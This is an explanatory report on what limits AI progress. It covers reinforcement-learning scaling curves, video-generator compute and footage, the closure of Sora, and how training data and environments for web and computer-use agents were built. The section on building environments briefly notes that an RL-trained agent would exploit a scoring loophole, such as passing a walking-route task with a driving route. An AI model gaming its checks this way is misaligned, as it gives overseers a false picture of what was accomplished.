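The project used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. For the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and continued training to 100,000, and the measurements stayed close to the prediction. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters at a time, fitting up to 16,000 hours and checking the prediction up to 45,000. These two tests support predictions up to two to three times the compute used for the fit, but the ceiling itself remains an extrapolation. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences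 between methods mean little.

Khatri and colleagues then compared design choices to see which of them raise the ceiling.

| Change | Result in direct comparison |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling; beat the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Longer answers, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
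| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer loss formulas | Much higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
| Less idle time for the chips | Nearly the same ceiling, reached much faster |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | Little difference |
| More attempts per problem with fewer problems per batch | Little difference |

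Numerical precision matters because one program generates the attempts and another trains the model. Rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the algorithm depends on the ratio of those probabilities. A developer who didn't know this might have blamed the lower ceiling on a shortage of good problems.

Some of these effects did not hold up in a second test. The researchers combined the best choices into ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 hours. None of the reversals changed the ceiling much, and most affected only speed. Going back to an older loss formula, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but gave a similar ceiling. This is probably because several of the fixes address the same instability, so each matters less once the others are in place. The first comparisons also lasted only about 4,000 hours, which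 makes their estimated ceilings less certain.

When a training run levels off, a developer may still be able to reach a higher score with a larger model or longer answers, both of which take more compute. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that the task has become data-limited.

### A straight line fits as well, for a while

An S-curve implies that the gains from reinforcement learning on a given model will eventually level off. Some developers instead report that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested both shapes, reports that Meta found this straight-line pattern for training scores on its Muse Spark model.

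They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second version on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Within the fitted range, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The scores of the model trained on both started to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

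This result makes it hard to tell early whether more compute will continue to help. The middle of an S-curve looks straight, so a good fit there cannot show how far away the ceiling is. Predictions were reliable for mathematics at up to twice the compute but less so for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more. Khatri and colleagues had tested their predictions mainly on held-out problems from the training collection, which is an easier test. Their joint run on mathematics and code also followed clean curves on held-out problems of both kinds.

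Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both curves fit. In their model of training, a language model first selects a strategy, such as exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes successful strategies more probable. For a single training problem, they prove that both curves approximate the resulting improvement over a limited range. The errors stay below 1% if the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points over the fitted range. The proof assumes that the language model's skill at carrying out a strategy has stopped improving, so it describes a late stage of training at best.

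### New skills or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing skills more reliably, the model must still learn those skills in pre-training, which requires human text. If reinforcement learning can also create new skills, training on problems that a program generates and checks could take a model far beyond what it learned from human text, as self-play did in Go.

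Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after training at different numbers of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share that it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training might raise Pass@1 but lower Pass@1024. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.001%. Average Pass@1 rises from about 15% to 40%, but average Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 1,024 attempts.

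Earlier studies had disagreed on whether training increases the range of problems a model can solve. As Cheng and colleagues recount, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. Liu and colleagues reported the same year that prolonged training, about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, increased the range of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve.

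Cheng and colleagues found both patterns, but the most common, especially in mathematics, was a higher Pass@1 and a lower Pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The largest increases in range generally came on tasks where the original model did poorly. The training problems also mattered. Adding coding problems reversed the direction in which Pass@1024 changed on a set of programming contests.

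The researchers also examined the strategies each model used on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question. Training on mathematics reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 of the original model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is faster.

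These new strategies do not show that the model acquired a new skill. If the original model used a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 responses would still have a 44% chance of missing it. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage could widen or narrow just because existing strategies become more or less probable, but they do not show that this is all that happened. A much larger sample from the original model would help, since a strategy missing from 100,000 responses is more likely to be new. Checking only the final answer can also mislead, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Wen and colleagues, whom Cheng and colleagues cite, found that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model appears to have the wider range.

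For a developer, a skill that a model very rarely shows is about as little use as one it lacks. Raising the chance of a correct solution from one in a thousand to one in two makes the model useful. The difference between a rare skill and a missing one matters more for planning. A strategy that almost never appears will rarely earn a reward, so more compute may not bring it out in a reasonable time. The developer would then need human examples, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar.

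### Transfer from mathematics to other tasks

Verifiable problems would be even more valuable if practising them also improved tasks that no program can score. Cheng and colleagues found no general rule for how practice on one kind of task affects others. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on many other tasks, either Qwen or Google's Gemma 3 improved while the other got worse, even though both had trained on the same problems. Adding coding problems improved coding, but not every other task.

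The researchers also trained both models to copy 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma then got worse at every task outside the training subject. Qwen got worse at many tasks but improved on some. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did better than the models trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen may have done better than Gemma because the solutions came from a related model. Reinforcement learning generally did less damage to other skills, though it still caused some. Because transfer varies with the model and problem set, a developer would need to measure it in each case rather than assume that progress in mathematics will improve, for example, legal writing.

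### What each gain costs

Even where more compute keeps helping, the gain may be too small to justify the cost. In OpenAI's chart introducing o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so both hundredfold figures are estimates based on the spacing of the marks. By these estimates, ten times the reinforcement learning compute improves the score about as much as three times the inference compute, and going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. In Hex, by contrast, ten times the training compute replaced 15 times the inference compute.

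The first increases in reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to total training compute, because developers started from a small base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Ten times as much would have raised its total training compute by only about a third. Once a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

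As with the Hex agents, such an increase reduces total compute only if people use the model enough. If ten times the reinforcement learning cuts inference compute to a third for the same quality, a developer in DeepSeek's position would save compute overall once inference would otherwise use more than about half as much compute as pre-training. If reinforcement learning already used as much compute as pre-training, the threshold would be 13.5 times the pre-training compute.

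There are good reasons not to treat the figure of 10,000 as a constant. It comes from one company's charts for one competition, and Khatri and colleagues measured much faster gains within single runs. On their curve with B at about 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. This does not contradict the OpenAI chart, because the curve tracks a share of the gain available to one model, while the chart tracks a score. The curve also flattens soon afterwards. Better methods can reduce the compute needed, as the improvement from reducing idle time shows. Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that the larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning to beat the smaller one, so more pre-training can reduce the compute needed for later practice. That comparison leaves out the extra compute used to pre-train the larger model.

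Part of the gain may also come from longer answers. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing more tokens raised the performance ceiling, which fits the view that reinforcement learning partly teaches a model to make good use of extra reasoning. A developer who wants that gain has to pay for the extra tokens in every answer. The measured benefit of training compute can therefore depend on whether the test fixes answer length or allows unlimited reasoning.

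None of these curves shows what adding problems would achieve, because Khatri and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed and left scaling laws for the amount of RL data to future work. To compare the effect of more problems with that of more computing power, a developer would have to train the same model on, say, 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 problems of similar difficulty, continue each run until its score levelled off, and compare the scores at which they levelled off.

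Until somebody publishes such a comparison, prices can serve as a rough guide. Suppose a chip-hour costs $4 and an expert charges $50 for a new problem with a checked answer (both prices are invented). The largest run of Khatri and colleagues would then cost $400,000, or less than $8 per training problem, and adding 10% to the collection of problems would cost $260,000. Around the midpoint of the curve, more compute is probably the better purchase, since doubling it yields 30% of the possible gain. At four times the midpoint, the next doubling yields only about 4%, so harder problems or a larger model look more promising. Mathematics and code are therefore compute-limited early in such a run and may become data-limited as suitably difficult problems run out.

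## Video generation: abundant footage and expensive training

Developers of video generators have used very little of the footage that exists. Meta trained its 2024 model on roughly 100 million clips of 4 to 16 seconds, according to its technical report, *Movie Gen* (2024). That is between 13 and 51 years of footage, while YouTube holds about 35,000 years, by Goldberg's figure. Each clip also takes a lot of computation to process. Both facts suggest that video generation is compute-limited, though the evidence is much weaker for unusual events and control over what happens on screen than for the general look of a clip.

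### How a video diffusion transformer works

A video diffusion transformer learns to turn random noise into a clip that matches a written description. In Meta's version, training on one clip takes four steps:

1. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the clip eightfold in height, width and time.
2. The program cuts the compressed clip into small patches, each of which becomes one token.
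3. It mixes the compressed clip x₁ with random noise x₀. For a random number t between 0 and 1, the mixture is x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.
4. The model receives the mixture, t and a caption, and predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. The loss is the squared error of this prediction.

To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little way in the predicted direction. The autoencoder then turns the result back into pixels. Meta's model takes 50 steps, which are smaller at the start because the early steps largely settle the scene and its motion. Meta's researchers found that these 50 steps closely reproduced the result of 1,000 equal ones.

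An operation called attention compares every token with every other token, so the model can match a ball in one frame to the same ball in the next. For n tokens, this takes n² comparisons, so doubling a clip's length quadruples the work. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which roughly halves the number of comparisons.

### One clip in tokens and operations

A 16-second clip at 16 frames a second has 256 frames. At 768 by 768 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, it contains 453 million numbers. Compression reduces the clip to a grid of 32 × 96 × 96 positions, and grouping these into two-by-two squares gives 32 × 48 × 48, or 73,728 tokens. A 500-word page is about 625 tokens, so the clip has as many tokens as about 118 pages of text.

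Meta's model has 30 billion parameters. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training on this clip once takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which hardly matter for a page of text but add another 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP here, calculated from the model's 48 layers and its width of 6,144. The chip from the earlier examples would take 81 seconds to perform the total of about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Doubling the clip's length would multiply the compute by 3.2, and a one-minute clip would need about ten times as much compute as this one.

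Developers therefore train mostly on short or low-resolution footage. Meta began with still images, continued with 395 million low-resolution clips (over four passes through the collection), and finished with only 74 million clips at full resolution. That last stage still took most of the compute. By the same arithmetic, the whole run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Chinchilla but less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total.

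Footage seems unlimited only relative to compute budgets of that size. Training a model like Meta's on all of YouTube once, at this resolution, would take about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or four and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer who used as much compute on video as the largest known training run could train on about a fifth of YouTube. If filters rejected most of the footage, that developer could run out of usable clips.

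### What more compute has bought

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which introduced the video generator Sora, contains the best-known demonstration that compute helps. It showed clips made from the same prompt and the same starting noise at 1, 4 and 32 times a base level of training compute. OpenAI found that quality improved markedly, but the comparison includes no measurements. The clips also came from successive points in training, so more compute came with more footage, as in the Waymo study.

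Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, measured the effect of scale. They first trained models with 17 to 260 million parameters on 2 to 12 billion tokens, searching for the best learning rate and batch size (the number of examples processed between updates). Then they ran five experiments at each of five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, to find the best model size for each. The results fitted

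N_opt = 1.58 × C^0.415

With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 2.6 times as large and trains on nearly four times as many tokens. For a budget of 5.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred times the largest budget used to fit the formula, the formula gives 640 million parameters. A model with 720 million parameters, trained at that budget, had a loss within 0.15% of the prediction.

When Yin and colleagues used the same settings for every run instead of tuning them, the formula gave model sizes that were too large. Two estimates of the exponent that should agree differed by 30%, compared with less than 4% with tuned settings. *Abra* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that the fit covers only small models. Yin and colleagues used low-resolution video and say their results may not carry over to higher resolutions.

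*Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study at the software company Adobe, found a different balance between model size and data. It covered models that use between 55 million and 4 billion parameters at a time, with settings tuned on a small model and adjusted by rule for each larger one. For video, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.53 to 0.56, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.5 times as large and nearly three times as many tokens. For images, the exponent was 0.48 to 0.52, close to an even split.

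Both studies recommend increasing model size and the amount of training data, but they differ on which should grow faster. Neither shows what happens when the footage runs out. Ge and colleagues never repeated a clip within a training run, so their curves apply to a developer with unlimited footage. Both studies also measure loss instead of the quality that a viewer sees, though this matters less because Meta's researchers found that loss on unseen videos agreed well with human judgements of quality.

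Design changes can also save compute. Most layers of the Adobe model keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so their compute grows in proportion to the clip's length. Together with layers that use only a seventh of their specialised parts for each token, this let the model match a conventional design's loss with 7.3 times less training compute.

### Training with a hundredth of the footage

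In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, a team at the French laboratory valeo.ai varied the amount of distinct footage used to train a model with 135 million parameters. They kept the length of training at 12.5 million clips of 2.5 seconds each, counting repeats. Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so that the model saw each clip about 200 times, raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. At 5.5 hours, or nearly 2,000 passes, the loss rose sharply.

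In the same paper, a model with 296 million parameters had a loss of 0.0909 at 10 million clips, against 0.0967 for one with 135 million parameters. Slightly more than doubling the model's size, and so roughly doubling the compute, lowered the loss by 0.0058, while a hundred times more footage lowered it by 0.0041. Unless driving video is almost free, money spent on compute therefore lowers the loss more at this scale than money spent on footage.

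Longer training is a less attractive use of compute than the paper's summary might suggest. The researchers call it the fastest way to improve a given model, because the loss falls steeply with the number of clips seen. But their fitted curve for the 135-million-parameter model levels off at 0.092, so after 10 million clips the loss can fall only about 0.005 further. A model with 1.1 billion parameters already had a loss of 0.083 after the same number of clips.

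Text models overfit after far fewer passes than this. The researchers suggest that video models overfit more slowly because training adds new noise to a clip each time it is used, so the model never sees exactly the same example twice, but they did not test this. In Xu and colleagues' text experiments, stronger weight decay for the standard models largely removed a similar advantage, so the noise may not be the cause.

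The result may not hold for larger models. The team restricted the footage for only one model, and they expect new footage to matter again for larger models that train for longer. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the full collection. Their formula, fitted to models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, predicted a loss of 0.0753, but the measured loss was 0.0781. Because of this 3.6% error, the improvement over the 1.1-billion-parameter model was over a third smaller than predicted. The team attributes the gap to a lower learning rate, which they needed to keep training stable.

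Driving is also a narrow subject. Fifty-five hours can show most of what roads, cars and buildings usually look like, but a general video generator also has to depict cooking, surgery and weddings. Average loss barely measures performance on rare events. If one clip in 10,000 shows a collision, a model could get every collision wrong with almost no effect on the average. A convincing test for general video would repeat the experiment with varied footage and a model of several billion parameters, and would score unusual scenes separately.

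### What the footage lacks

Much raw video is unsuitable for training. Meta filtered out clips with low resolution, large borders or too much on-screen text, then those with no motion, a shaking camera or slideshow effects. It also removed near-duplicates and sampled each group of similar clips in proportion to the square root of the group's size, so a subject with 100 times as many clips as another appeared only ten times as often. This makes a collection more varied, but it can't add subjects that nobody filmed.

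For the final stage of training, Meta needed clips with good lighting, natural movement and accurate captions. Automatic filters reduced a large pool to a few million candidates. People then picked the best clips, chose the most compelling seconds of each and corrected the captions. Clips of this quality are scarce, and getting more of them takes labour as well as computing power.

Detailed captions would also be scarce if people had to write them. Meta instead used two versions of a language model that can process video, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to caption the entire training set, averaging 100 words per caption. Compute replaced human work, although people still had to correct mistakes in the captions for the final stage. Most users type fewer than ten words, so Meta added another language model that expands a short request into the kind of long description the generator trained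 on.

Sound matched to video does not seem especially scarce. Meta trained a separate 13-billion-parameter model on about a million hours of audio to produce sound effects and music that fit a video. But few paired examples exist for editing. To learn to add a hat to a person in a film, a model would ideally train on the same shot with and without the hat. Meta devised a way to train its editing model without such pairs. The gap is in coverage rather than quantity or quality, so more ordinary clips would not fill it.

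Unusual subjects show a similar gap. When a prompt asks for a panda playing the piano or a person flying, the model may produce an almost still picture or move only the camera. *Movie Gen* attributes this to limited training data for such scenes. Footage of rare physical events is also scarce. A simulator could generate some of it, but a video model trained on that footage would also learn the simulator's errors.

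Privacy and ownership restrict the footage that a developer may use. Driving video shows faces and licence plates, so NATIX, the company that supplied the 5,500 hours, blurred them before the valeo.ai team used the footage. NATIX gathered the recordings in 28 countries between June and December 2025, but by August 2026 it had released only 100 hours to the public, against an initial target of over 2,000. Developers of general video models disclose less about their footage, and Ge and colleagues describe theirs only as a large curated collection.

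Licensing fees could make video generation data-limited instead of compute-limited. At the invented rate of $2 per chip-hour, training Meta's model once on a 16-second clip costs about 4.5 cents. If the owner of the footage charged $1 a minute (also invented), the clip would cost 27 cents, six times as much as the training. A developer who had to license everything would buy fewer clips and repeat them more often. The driving experiment suggests that this would do little harm to average quality, but the collection would contain fewer unusual scenes.

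### Faults that scale has reduced

The clearest example of a fault that shrinks with scale is objects changing shape or vanishing between frames. In the driving study, models with fewer than 20 million parameters got the layout of a street right but soon lost track of individual objects. A 135-million-parameter model correctly continued a left turn, but the motion became incoherent over longer stretches. At 1.1 billion parameters, the clips broke down after about 2.5 seconds, and at 9 billion they stayed coherent for the full five seconds shown. The researchers judged these selected examples themselves. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) similarly credits larger-scale training with giving the first Sora simple forms of object permanence, meaning that objects continue to exist while hidden.

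Scores improve less uniformly. Researchers often use the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistics of real and generated clips; lower is better. When the driving model grew from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, its distance fell from 89 to 76 on one version of this measure but rose from 34 to 37 on another.

Making the model larger barely improved control over the car's path. The valeo.ai team gave the models a path for the car to follow and measured how far the car in the generated video strayed from it. The average error was 3.92 metres with 1.1 billion parameters and 3.84 with 9 billion. Without a given path, the errors were 4.90 and 4.02 metres, so the larger model predicted the car's movement better, but providing the path reduced its error by only 0.18 metres, compared with 0.98 for the smaller model. The larger model's lower learning rate may partly explain its small gain. The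 training paths also contained errors because another program had estimated them from the video, and more compute for the generator would not remove those errors.

In 2024, the first version of Sora could generate a minute of video. Longer clips don't necessarily require longer training examples. Ge and colleagues trained a model on clips of about five seconds and generated 30 seconds of video. Image quality in the last five seconds was only 6.5% worse by a standard measure, compared with more than 50% worse for an earlier design. The improvement came from a design that doesn't store fixed positions in time, so moments beyond the fifth second differ less from the model's training examples. But the measure judges single frames, so it doesn't detect implausible changes between them, such as a glass refilling itself.

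Physical accuracy is the hardest of these qualities to track. In September 2025, OpenAI described Sora 2 as more physically accurate, realistic and controllable than earlier systems, but this is a developer's account of its own product. Yin and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no standard metric for the quality of generated video, and Meta had people compare pairs of clips because automatic scores were unreliable. Meta's public test has 1,003 prompts, including some about liquids, gravity and collisions. Without scores on such prompts for models of several sizes, trained on different amounts of footage, nobody can tell whether the remaining physical errors come from too little compute or too few examples.

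### The cost of serving video

Generating video for users also takes far more compute than generating text. Meta's model generates a clip in 50 steps. It runs twice in each step, once with the prompt and once without, because exaggerating the difference between the two outputs makes the video follow the prompt more closely. A 16-second clip takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 45 minutes on the chip from the earlier examples. That is roughly 29,000 times the compute a language model of the same size needs to write a page. At $2 per chip-hour, the clip costs about $1.50, excluding the cost of running another model to enlarge it to full high definition.

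Costs like these contributed to the closure of Sora, the best-known video product. OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, announced in March 2026 that it would close it, and withdrew it on April 26. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that generating videos for users cost $15 million a day, and quotes an executive who called this "currently completely unsustainable". *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the closure to the amount of compute Sora used.

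Other accounts give more weight to OpenAI's other uses for the chips. Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to free computing power for coding and business products, and that the bills themselves were not the reason. Downloads had also fallen steeply after the launch. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) mentions a planned stock market listing as a further motive. The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney would have let users generate more than 200 of its characters and taken a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

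High serving costs did not lead every company to drop video. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that xAI and Google continued with video while OpenAI cut it, and that OpenAI planned to bring Sora back. The decision to close Sora therefore reflects OpenAI's choice about how to use scarce chips more than a general limit on video products.

The closure also does not show that video generation is compute-limited. A chip shortage makes computing power more expensive. If the price of footage stays the same, this moves the task towards being data-limited, even though developers would complain mainly about the lack of chips.

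## Web-browsing and computer-use agents: where the missing data came from

Operating a web browser or a desktop computer is usually called a data-limited task because developers of these agents started with almost no recordings of the behaviour they wanted. Developers of video generators, by contrast, had far more footage than they used. Agents now score far higher than they did at first. Published experiments show fairly well why scores rose for small open models, but much less about why they rose for the leading commercial ones.

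### One step of an agent

A web-browsing or computer-use agent is a language model, usually one that can also process images, connected to a program that operates the computer. At each step, the program gives the model the user's request, the current page or screen, and a record of earlier steps, and the model outputs an action. When a web page is provided as text, its elements are numbered, so if the list contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the model can output "click [1582]". An agent that works from screenshots has to give the coordinates of the click instead, such as 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The program carries out the action and sends the model the changed screen. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit.

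Early agents were bad at using websites and desktop programs. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 812 tasks in working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management pages. The best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set 369 tasks on a real desktop with programs such as a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. The best model completed 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people, and no model completed more than 6.57% of the tasks that needed several programs. The models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that had not worked, and lacked basic knowledge of how the programs behave.

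### Pages without clicks

These models had trained on enormous amounts of web text, but a web page shows the result of somebody's work and leaves out the steps. An airline's site describes its refund policy, for example, but no public page records which buttons a customer pressed to get a refund. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScaleCUA* that people routinely archive captioned pictures but not these sequences of actions, called trajectories. Trajectories also go out of date when a company redesigns its software.

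Records of professional work are even rarer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, explains that companies seldom share complete workflows because these contain sensitive data and depend on in-house tools. Public material therefore consists mostly of introductory tutorials. This is a shortage of coverage, as in Davidson's spreadsheet example.

### Recording people

The most direct remedy is to record people at work. Mind2Web, a data set from 2023, has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with about seven steps per task. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly ten times as many tasks. Their tool ran in the background on annotators' own computers and recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. Another program then condensed thousands of small mouse movements and key presses into an average of 18.6 actions per task. For each click, it also searched for a video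 frame from before the mouse began to move. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

The result was 22,625 demonstrations in over 140 applications and 190 websites. Collecting them took six months and cost about $20,000. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, annotators worked about 2,300 hours, for a little under $9 an hour. Adding written reasoning brought the total to about $32,000, or $1.41 per demonstration. The total excludes the researchers' time and the development of the recording tool.

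A model trained only on the recorded actions from 27,000 demonstrations completed just 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger general model, write out the reasoning behind each step, at about 60 cents per task. Claude also compared the screens before and after each action and marked mistaken steps. They did not train their model to imitate the marked steps, but the reasoning for the following step explained what had gone wrong, so the model also learned to notice and correct errors.

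With this and other changes to the training recipe, the score rose to 18.5%. In a narrower test on 17,000 demonstrations, replacing a shorter kind of reasoning from earlier work with the new reasoning raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%. The original recordings therefore lacked quality as well as quantity, and a better general model supplied part of what was missing.

More demonstrations also helped. With the full recipe, a model trained on 7,000 demonstrations from Ubuntu, the operating system used in the test, scored 9.8%, compared with 18.5% for one trained on all 27,000. Most of the additional demonstrations came from Windows and macOS, so a lot of what people do on one system transfers to another.

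### Labelling other people's recordings

People have published many screen recordings, but a video doesn't record which keys the person pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this problem for the game Minecraft with an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than imitating a player, which requires predicting the next action without seeing the frames that follow. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player probably pressed the key that opens it.

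The researchers paid contractors to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse. From 1,962 hours of these recordings, the labelling model learned to identify key presses with 90.6% accuracy and to track mouse movements closely. The team then gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, kept the 70,000 hours without overlays or unsuitable game modes, and labelled them automatically. Each hour of paid recording yielded about 36 hours of training data. Even 100 hours of recordings were enough to train a fairly accurate labelling model.

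Training a 500-million-parameter agent on the labelled videos took nine days on 720 chips, or about 156,000 chip-hours. The agent learned to chop down trees and build crafting tables, though it built only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After further training by reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which take a skilled player over 20 minutes. Reinforcement learning alone would have made almost no progress, because collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. As in StarCraft, human examples brought the agent close enough to success for practice to help.

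Later projects apply the method to ordinary software. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a labelling model that was trained on recordings made with the OpenCUA tool and finds clicks, drags, scrolling and typing in unlabelled screen videos. The model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) compares two consecutive screenshots and predicts the type of action, its position and any typed text. Software is harder to label than Minecraft in one respect, because a menu click and a keyboard shortcut can lead to the same next screen. If the available videos are mostly tutorials for beginners, labelling them cannot supply the missing data on professional work.

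The measured size of such collections depends heavily on the unit. *CUA-Suite* (2026), which contributes 55 hours of video of people using computers, argues that the 2 million screenshots in ScaleCUA amount to less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames a second. This conversion makes ScaleCUA look smaller than it is, because successive video frames are mostly near-duplicates, and an agent can learn more from a screenshot of a new screen than from another second of the same one. Continuous video has advantages for dragging and other movements, where the frames between two actions matter.

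### Agents that collect their own trajectories

Agents can also explore software without a person. Liu and colleagues first had general models such as GPT-4o and Claude explore, but these kept choosing similar actions. A much simpler program that clicked at random, while avoiding screens it had already seen, covered more of the software. Its trajectories had no goal, so the researchers cut them into shorter stretches and had a language model describe what each accomplished. This produced 15,000 trajectories, which they combined with 4,000 from human experts.

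The aimless trajectories helped more on websites than on the desktop. Adding them to the public data used to train a 3-billion-parameter model raised its score on a revised set of WebArena tasks from 8.4% to 14.3%, but raised its OSWorld score only from 7.9% to 8.5%, or about two tasks. That difference isn't evidence that the trajectories helped on the desktop, because Wang and colleagues found that one of their models gave different results when little more than the system date had changed, even with randomness turned off.

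A developer can get purposeful trajectories by giving an agent real tasks and keeping only the successful attempts. One of Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks on the first attempt and 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. On training tasks of similar difficulty, 16 attempts would yield correct examples for about twice as many tasks as the model normally solves, but none for the other 61%. A stronger agent can supply some of those. Wang and colleagues added 8,000 trajectories generated by OpenAI's o3, with a second model locating items on screen. Developers also need a reliable way to recognise successful attempts, which is why copies of websites with built-in scoring became so important.

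### How an environment is built, and what it costs

Live websites are poor places to train agents because their content changes and many block automated visitors. Zhou and colleagues instead set up their own sites with open-source software and filled them with data sampled from real ones. Their code-hosting site, for example, runs GitLab and contains copies of real projects. A script returns every site to the same starting state after each attempt. Annotators wrote 241 task templates with blanks for details such as names, then filled in the blanks to make 812 tasks. A program scores each attempt by comparing the agent's answer with the known one or by inspecting the site's database, so the agent gets credit however it reaches the right result.

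For desktop tasks, Xie and colleagues ran the operating system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program can reset to a saved state. Nine of the researchers prepared the tasks and wrote a scoring script for each. One script, for instance, checks whether an agent deleted Amazon's cookies by reading the browser's cookie data. The 369 tasks needed 134 scoring functions, so little of this work carries over between tasks. The team later had to recheck every task and repair those with outdated software, scoring errors or ambiguous instructions, which produced the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified.

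Longer tasks take far more labour to prepare. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. It runs on 31 copied websites and awards partial credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Two people independently completed each task to test it. This took roughly 350 hours, or $17,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, not counting design, programming and repairs.

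Much of the repair work involves closing loopholes. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would learn to exploit that loophole. The team also tried having a language model propose tasks, but the proposed tasks used unrealistic files, combined unrelated operations and were open to the same kind of cheating. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks.

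Universities and AI companies share the cost of the open resources. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, arranged the recording of OpenCUA's Ubuntu demonstrations and supplied the chips for training. Leading laboratories keep their own environments private. The publication Transformer put AI companies' spending on outside data of all kinds at billions of dollars a year.

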